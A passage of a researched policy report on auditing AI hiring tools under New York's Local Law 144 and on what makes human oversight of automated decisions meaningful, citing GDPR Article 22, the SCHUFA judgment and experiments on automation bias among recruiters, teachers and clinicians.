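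Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says the enforcing department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Connecticut modelled part of a new law on Local Law 144 but left out the audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants about a tool's purpose and the data it uses. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers an incentive to test that New York's law does not provide.

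### What auditors say about their work

Auditors outside New York have long described similar difficulties. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who work on or around algorithmic audits and interviewed ten leading figures in the field. They concluded that governments should require independent audits against clearly defined standards, make the main findings public and consider accrediting auditors. Local Law 144 makes audits mandatory and public, but it does not accredit auditors or set a standard that tools must meet.

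Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners in 2024 and compared their needs with the software available to them. Most of this software helps auditors evaluate systems, while much less of it helps them find out who has been harmed or get anyone to act on the results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) draws on that work to call for laws that let auditors see proprietary information and protect them when they publish. It also warns of a conflict of interest when a firm audits a company it also advises.

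Access is a particular problem in New York because most employers rent their tools. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor holds the training data and the inner workings of the model. Usually, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can inspect them. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed often struggled to get even the applicant data they needed.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how an audit's performance changes with three resources: model access, data and computing power. More data can sometimes make up for less access, and extra data or computing power may make an important audit possible even when the company refuses to open its model. For the impact ratio, at least, complete records of who applied and who was selected matter more than access to the model's parameters.

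An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The best evidence that such rules matter comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their emissions.

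Factory emissions are easier to measure than bias, so the size of the effect may differ for AI. But employers in New York also choose and pay their own auditors, and the experiment improved both the audit reports and the factories' conduct without replacing audits.

Good evidence on AI audits is rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed publications on audits of AI components within larger systems, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Many resembled ordinary evaluations more than formal audits and lacked an established standard or a clearly independent auditor. Published proposals therefore provide little evidence of how such audits perform in practice.

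### Audits that changed behaviour

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known success. It audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a picture of their face. The researchers collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran these through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++, with no more access than an ordinary customer. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

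Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%.

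The contrast suggests that being named in public made a difference, although the companies were not chosen at random and may have improved more on these portraits than on faces in general. Amazon disputed the findings. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily not supply it to American police. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but it took the protests to bring about these decisions.

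In another case, an audit preceded a control that works at runtime. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook, gave them all the same target audience and recorded who saw them. The audience was 90% male for timber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. The American government was already pursuing the company over housing advertisements. In a 2022 settlement, the company, now called Meta, agreed to build software that compares who sees a housing advertisement with who is eligible to see it, and corrects the difference while the advertisement is still running. The audit had documented the kind of problem that this software was meant to correct. An outside reviewer checked whether the software met the agreed targets, which gave outsiders some reason to believe that it worked.

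Audits can also help people long after a decision. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) covers a risk score that the Dutch student finance agency used between 2012 and 2023 to choose which students to check for grant misuse. The audit used data on more than 250,000 students and found disparities between students of Dutch origin and students with a non-European migration background. After this and other investigations, the Dutch government apologised and set aside €61 million for affected students. The money came too late for anyone who had left university because a grant was wrongly withdrawn. Years of earlier records could have revealed the pattern sooner.

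These are selected cases, and audits that achieved nothing rarely become well known. The cases show that an audit can work without access to a model's internals or checking each decision. Companies or governments acted because the findings were public and specific, and because customers, campaigners or courts could pressure them.

### Why the audits failed and what runtime observation would change

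Three quarters of the Local Law 144 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used records of tools in use. Most of the audits were therefore already a form of observation, carried out once a year, so the law's failures don't prove that audits come too early or too late. Observing the tools more often would remove some causes of failure but not others.

The law's narrow scope is part of the problem. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy, and auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of impact ratios were missing because of this exemption, mostly those for indigenous groups. A monitor would miss the same groups if the employer set it up to compute the same ratios. Longer records would help with small groups. Observation could also cover the recruiter's decisions, and so show how the whole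 process treats applicants.

The discretion the law leaves to employers did more damage. An employer decides whether its tool is in scope, chooses its auditor, and can withhold a bad result at little risk. If a law required runtime monitoring on the same terms, employers could declare their tools exempt from that too, though records from operation could make such a declaration easier to check. If recruiters had approved 98% of the tool's proposals, an authority would have reason to doubt that the score was only one factor among several, although the recruiters might have made the same choices independently. This check would work only if the employer had to keep the records and the authority could demand them. Wright and colleagues prefer the simpler remedy of covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer says about its use.

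Weak enforcement damages monitoring as much as it damages audits. A department that overlooked at least 16 of 17 possible violations in published documents is unlikely to do better with millions of log entries. Automatic alerts could at most reduce the work of finding violations. The problem also extends beyond audits. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm that American federal agencies had implemented only some of 45 requirements on AI, fewer than 40%.

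Runtime observation would mainly improve the audit method. An employer that computed its ratios every month from its own applicants, at its own cut-off and for the current version of the tool, would avoid the problems with pooled data, invented scores and the median. It would also learn of a change within months instead of a year, though small samples would still be a limitation. But the method cannot be the main reason the law achieved so little. The face-analysis audits were also snapshots based on a single measure, yet the companies changed their products. In New York, even when an audit found ratios below 0.80, the law did not require anyone to explain them or change the tool.

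More frequent observation does not fill the gap in demographic data either, because a log does not contain the sex or race of an applicant who chose not to state it. The Dutch auditors tested software that looks for disparities without data on ethnic origin. It grouped cases by their other characteristics and searched for clusters with unusual outcomes. The software found disparities that investigators already knew about, but simulations showed that the method can mislead. An employer would therefore still need some demographic data to check what the clusters mean.

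## When a human's part in a decision is legitimate

An employer in New York City can avoid the audit requirement for a hiring tool by saying that its recruiters weigh the tool's score against other factors. European data protection law also treats a decision differently if a person takes part in it. How both laws apply to hiring depends heavily on whether a recruiter takes part, so it matters what the recruiter contributes.

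A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept how the organisation reached it, even if they dislike the result. A recruiter who must approve every shortlist is in the loop, but Baum and Laux stress that this is not enough unless the recruiter also has the capacity, information and authority to use that position.

### Better decisions, or someone to answer for them

One reason to involve a person is to get better decisions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from this idea in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where they treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and judge overseers by whether they can do that. A recruiter may notice, for instance, that the tool misread a foreign diploma. If the recruiter's corrections don't improve the shortlists, this reason for involving a recruiter no longer applies.

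Another reason is what the organisation owes the people it decides about. A rejected applicant may want to explain something the application left out, learn why they failed, and have someone answer for the rejection. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe accountability as answering to a forum that can question an actor, judge it and require a correction. A log can be evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, most of them research papers, and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37 but a way to challenge an agent's action in only one. Developers may have appeal procedures that they do not publish.

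The two reasons for involving a human, improving outcomes and giving people a hearing, don't always apply together, and neither applies to a person who cannot change anything. An analyst who studies a year of scores and gets the provider to stop the tool marking down career breaks may improve thousands of decisions without speaking to an applicant. A manager who hears every complaint and explains every rejection may still pick slightly worse candidates than the tool would have.

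### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They have *causal power*, meaning they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They have *epistemic access*, meaning they know enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it. They have *self-control*, meaning they can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or hopelessly bored person may be unable to do. They have *fitting intentions*, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk.

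In this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings of applicants of colour is fully responsible for the results, but is not an effective overseer. A recruiter who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a bad rejection cannot safeguard against it and does not deserve blame for it.

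*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into practical questions. Is the relevant information available to the overseers, can they detect it, and do they interpret it correctly? Can they intervene, and is intervention feasible in the circumstances? Together, the two papers suggest six things to check about the recruiter.

| Condition | What the recruiter needs | How it can fail |
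| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to change the result | Authority to add or remove names | The tool has already sent rejections to everyone below the cut-off |
| Access to the relevant facts | The application itself, and signs that a score may be unreliable | The screen shows only names and scores |
| Competence | Knowledge of the job and of the tool's typical mistakes | Training covers the software's menus but not its errors |
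| Time | Enough to read the application and form a view | Two hundred approvals are due the same afternoon |
| Fitting motives | A wish to prevent unfair rejections as well as to fill the post | The employer rewards only fast hiring |
| Freedom from penalty for disagreeing | No extra cost for overruling the tool | Every override requires a written report, while agreement takes one click |

Sterz and colleagues say that competence makes the four conditions easier to meet and that time pressure can undermine them, but they do not count competence and time as separate conditions. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that current rules seem to assume people already have the judgement needed for oversight, but that schools and employers would have to teach it. They have not yet tested that proposal.

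A recruiter who can open an applicant's file may still lack the facts needed to judge a score. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the tool may then score these applicants too low. A hiring manager who sees only the score cannot know this. In the proposed design, a warning tool monitors sound quality and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the interview independently. A technician watches for shifts between groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Writing down these roles also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

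Even a well-informed recruiter may have the wrong incentives. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who appear less suitable. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets may reward people for accepting the tool's output quickly. Having to explain decisions may make a recruiter more attentive, but having to file a report after each override may lead them to accept a doubtful score. An employer could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the recruiter agreed with the tool.

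People who see a score first tend to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers form their own view before seeing the software's output, though this takes longer and people like such systems less. The job must also be bearable, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight work, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks, autonomy and a sense that their contribution matters.

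### When the law looks past a human step

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A tool that automatically rejects every applicant who scores below a cut-off therefore falls under Article 22.

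Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent may leave the decision to a machine, but must still let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator likewise says that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because somebody has rubber-stamped it. Both expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to overrule the system, and to weigh its recommendation alongside all other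 relevant information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up a related problem in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase some of it. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

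The CJEU rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The National Law Review reports that the court held that calculating a score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the court relied on the referring German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

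The German court had also warned of a gap in protection. If only the lender made the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual does not invoke it.

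By the same reasoning, if recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score, a hiring tool may be making the decisions, whatever the employer's process chart shows. The judgment concerned a separate company that sold scores to lenders, so it does not settle every case in which an employer runs its own tool. High agreement between recruiters and the tool proves little by itself, so an authority would learn more by checking whether recruiters opened the applications and ever corrected an obvious mistake.

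If the recruiter takes a genuine part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the applicant loses the article's specific right to contest the result. A recruiter whose signature keeps the employer outside Article 22 may still provide far less oversight than Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

According to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, a proposal to amend the GDPR would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change.

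### Whether people find human decisions fairer

People seem to care who decides. Green cites two 2018 studies, by Binns and colleagues and by Lee, as evidence that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Lee's participants rated an algorithm as less fair than a human manager for hiring and evaluating staff, but about equally fair for assigning and scheduling work.

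Most hiring with AI is partly human and partly automated, and applicants know only what the employer tells them about it. Applicants who are told that "a recruiter reviews every application" cannot know whether the recruiter spends ten minutes or two seconds on each. Surveys can therefore show what applicants want from a hiring process, but are poor evidence of whether applicants are getting it.

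Reviewers are better placed to notice that they lack influence. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An auditor should therefore ask recruiters whether they have real influence. But Green also cites research in which people deferred to automated advice without realising it. Recruiters can tell the auditor whether they are allowed to overrule the tool, but they may not know whether they have stopped using their own judgment.

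### How a human presence can mislead

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare some talk of human involvement to "greenwashing", in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. Humanwashing means using the presence of a person to make an AI system look as good as possible without disclosing its possible downsides. They blame the loop metaphor in particular. In remote-controlled robotics the loop is real, because sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back to the machine. But in everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" only means being informed, so an employer could say a recruiter is in the loop when the recruiter only receives copies of the rejections.

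Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, and what evidence there is that they make a difference. They identify a legal incentive for humanwashing but do not measure how common it is. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention human involvement. Article 22 creates a similar incentive.

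Green's criticism applies even where everyone is sincere. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals, official guidance and documents about controversial risk assessment tools. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. None required anyone to test, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it. Green concludes from experiments and field studies that people mostly cannot. If so, the policies fail to protect people and, by promising a safeguard, also make it acceptable to use tools that nobody would trust alone.

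In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this. There is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some sentences, so its errors matter.

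Better reviewers would not fully answer Green's objection. Some people oppose police use of facial recognition because of the surveillance itself, even if the matches are accurate. Effective human review would make such a system easier to defend without removing the surveillance they object to.

A nominal overseer can also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

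Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Misled by other readings, the operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them obscured the roles of the control room's designers, the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and lax regulators.

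Sterz and colleagues' conditions explain why it was unfair to blame only the operators, who had the power to act but lacked essential knowledge. A recruiter who is allowed to overrule the tool but sees only a score is in a similar position if a rejected applicant sues.

Green also describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed the investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to introduce such a system.

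### Testing the overseers before relying on them

Green argues that a public agency should have to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any human oversight the agency plans to rely on works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green does not conclude that algorithms should run without people.

The right division of work depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would leave a decision mainly to the algorithm if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm's help only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

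The tests would start with members of the public, because these experiments are quick and cheap, and continue with practitioners in a laboratory. A private employer could run a similar test without a council's approval. It could give its recruiters 200 old applications, including some that the tool is known to have misjudged, and count how many of those errors they correct.

This remedy is a check before use, so the case against relying on human review at runtime leads back to testing in advance, but with people and software tested together. As with other advance tests, the results may not hold in use. Recruiters may take more care in a trial than on a busy afternoon, and their habits may change as they get used to the tool. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use an algorithm after they adopt it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

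Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about the evidence, which they consider mixed. They point to studies in which operators caught automated errors and to advances in the design of such systems. Experiments can help resolve this disagreement because it is about performance, but they cannot determine whether an applicant is owed a hearing.

### The case for imperfect human review

The strongest argument for human review is that it lets people appeal. Much of the evidence that people overrule algorithms badly comes from cases where they second-guess a prediction, but an applicant who appeals can supply facts the tool never had. A reviewer who learns that cancer treatment caused a gap in employment has a good reason to depart from the score. Green objects that a right to human review burdens people who have already suffered harm, many of whom do not know about the right or lack the means to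 use it. Employers could reduce that burden by telling every rejected applicant how to ask for a review and how soon they will get an answer.

Human review can also respect people's dignity by considering their particular circumstances. Green accepts that decisions that require ethical and contextual judgement need a human, but doubts that people should have a general right to one. On this view, the argument from dignity is strong when an applicant has an unusual career but weak when the question is whether a nurse has a licence. It does not justify routine approval by someone who never reads the application.

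Finally, somebody has to take responsibility for the decision. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk if each had the necessary power, knowledge and self-control. The recruiter can answer for the applications they had time to read, the personnel manager for the cut-off, and senior managers for buying the tool and setting the workload. Dividing responsibility makes it harder to turn the recruiter into a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

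A real hearing need not take much staff time. If the tool rejects 3,750 of 5,000 applicants a year, reviewing every rejection for half an hour would take 1,875 hours, roughly a full-time job. If only one rejected applicant in twenty asks for a review, the reviews would take about 94 hours. The employer could then give each applicant who asks a reviewer who reads the whole application, listens to the applicant and can reverse the result. Applicants who never ask would still depend on audits and statistics to reveal a fault in the tool.

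## Experiments with people who oversee AI decisions

A recruiter may have the authority and time to overrule a hiring tool and still miss its mistakes. Researchers test for this by giving some people deliberately wrong or biased advice and comparing their decisions with those of people who received better advice or none.

People overseeing a machine may tend to accept its errors (automation bias) or to reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement (*algorithm aversion*). How often they overrule the machine is therefore a poor measure of how well they oversee it.

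### Following a biased tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran one of the largest experiments with professionals in the summer of 2023. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

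A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a system that used gender and nationality as inputs. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest used a "fair" system without those two inputs. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the first system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

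The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the behavior as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

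Even this weak influence changed the outcomes. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the discriminatory one, under which Italian applicants also fared worse. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even slight deference to a biased hiring tool can lead to unequal outcomes. Suppose the tool prefers the man in every pair of one man and one woman, and recruiters choose him 55 times in 100. Women then get 45 jobs for every 55 that go to men, an impact ratio of 0.82, although the recruiters overrule the tool almost half the time. An auditor who took frequent overrides as proof of independent judgement would miss this effect.

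The experiment gave the professionals a financial reason to accept the discrimination. Their pay depended on applicants' performance, which the discriminatory hiring system predicted more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85%). Employers can face the same incentive, but real recruiters also have to consider the law.

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who saw their role as representing their employer. None said they were willing to challenge its guidelines, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but more attentive reviewers would not solve the problem. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

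Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online, rather than professional recruiters, to screen candidates for 16 occupations, and obtained usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men. Two were White, two belonged to another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers discarded rounds in which a participant picked him, so every remaining choice included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

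The AI was simulated. Its moderately biased version favoured either White candidates or the other group, at the same rate as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a separate test. Its severely biased version recommended candidates from only one group. The table compares how often the AI and the participants favoured the same group.

| Bias of the tool | Tool, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | Tool, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
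| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, towards the other group | 74% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, towards the other group | 100% | 91% | 100% | 86% |

Without advice, participants favoured White candidates in 49% of choices for high-paid jobs and 41% for low-paid ones. Neither figure differed significantly from the result with unbiased advice. When the tool was moderately biased, participants' choices were about as skewed as its recommendations. When it was severely biased, they showed some resistance but still went along with the bias in at least 85% of choices.

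The tool influenced even participants who rated its advice as poor. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-paid jobs, these participants were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice.

The two experiments differ partly because of how the researchers designed the choices. In the JRC experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had their own reasons to prefer one of them. In the Washington experiment, the candidates were about equally good, so no single choice to follow the tool was a mistake, and the discrimination appeared only across many choices. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether people catch errors, but a realistic test of whether a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time will stop a biased tool. Human review did not stop the biased tool in either experiment.

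### Errors in plain view

Other experiments test whether people correct a mistake they can see in a single case. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise, with its five answers already marked as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. It had either four correct answers, so that the fair score was 8 and the proposal was too harsh, or one correct answer, so that the fair score was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the proposed score came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked the teachers for their own score.

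When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers' own scores were on average 1.4 points from the fair score if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the average gap was 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

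The effect of the label is therefore modest. More worryingly, teachers left about half or more of a three-point error uncorrected, no matter who had supposedly made it, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. Some may have had their own reasons for giving a different score. In their comments, several wanted to take account of a student's illness or learning difficulties. But the finding about the AI label held when the researchers moved the fair score by a point in either direction.

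Harsh errors, in which a tool scores an applicant too low, matter especially in hiring because the company may never learn of them. An interview may reveal that an unsuitable applicant was scored too high, but a good applicant with too low a score is dropped before the interview.

The AI label had a clear effect on younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but no clear effect on their counterparts. The differences between these groups are too uncertain to conclude that technical confidence makes people worse overseers, but they don't support the idea that it makes them better. Teachers who rated the AI as more capable also tended to leave its harsh scores unchanged. They rated the AI after the scoring exercise, so some may have been justifying their earlier decisions.

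Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors more severely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

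### Doctors helped more often than misled

An experiment that contains only bad advice cannot show whether people would be better off without the tool. A trial with knee scans compared the effects of good and bad advice. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 scans, once with a real AI system and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. Before the trial, they saw examples of the system's correct and incorrect diagnoses, and each diagnosis came with a measure of confidence.

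With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 assisted diagnoses, they changed a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice 833 times, and a right answer to a wrong one after incorrect advice 132 times. Those 132 cases of automation bias made up 45.5% of the remaining mistakes, although the tool prevented about six times as many errors as it caused in this way.

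The clinicians were also fairly good at telling good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician kept the right answer about three times in four. When the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong, the clinician switched to the right answer about 97% of the time. The AI alone was right in about 91% of cases, and together they did better than either did alone. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had ever misled them, even though they had sometimes given up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

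In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI, presumably because those people were better at judging when to trust it.

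Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used AI systems much weaker than today's, but later evidence from medicine is consistent with their results. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. If a tool outperforms its overseer on average, overruling it will often make the decision worse. Some overrides still rescue a patient or an applicant, so a reviewer needs to know which cases to doubt.

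### What has helped

Many proposed remedies for automation bias have little evidence to support them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), a survey of reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommended remedies rather than assessing how well they worked. Individual experiments have tested several remedies, with mixed results.

One idea is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this with about 200 online participants, alongside two other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the advice. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing an explanation, but people liked them less. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion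 first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional references, who scored 75%. Judging first may still keep a reviewer's opinion independent, but it does not reliably produce better decisions.

Warnings take less effort, and their wording matters. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of coloured cells, with advice from an AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of sample. Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less than students who received no information. Giving the equivalent figure, that it was right 80% of the time, did not help. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also worked.

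The third experiment was less encouraging. Participants using the AI misjudged 32% of the misleading samples if they had received a general warning and 35% if they had not, compared with 4% for people working without AI. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but often failed to recognize which answers were wrong. More than four in five noticed errors, and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 16.7%.

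The tool's influence continued after the researchers switched it off. Working on their own, participants who had used it without a warning then misjudged 24% of the misleading samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the tool. Vicente and Matute interpret this as evidence that the warning protected participants, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never used the tool. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly either, so the evidence is weak. If recruiters absorb a hiring tool's bias in the same way, their decisions will stay biased for some time after the tool is removed.

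*Check the box!* (2023) reports an experiment on AI-based selection of job applicants, in which the quality of participants' decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the system's advice. Vicente and Matute cite it as a case in which telling people about the system's errors may have made them check more without clearly protecting the quality of their decisions.

Explanations have an even less certain record. Some experiments find that they help people spot errors, while others find that they increase misplaced trust. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and co-authors showed hospital clinicians in 13 American states vignettes of seriously ill patients with advice from systematically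 biased AI. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding images that highlighted what the AI had relied on made no significant difference.

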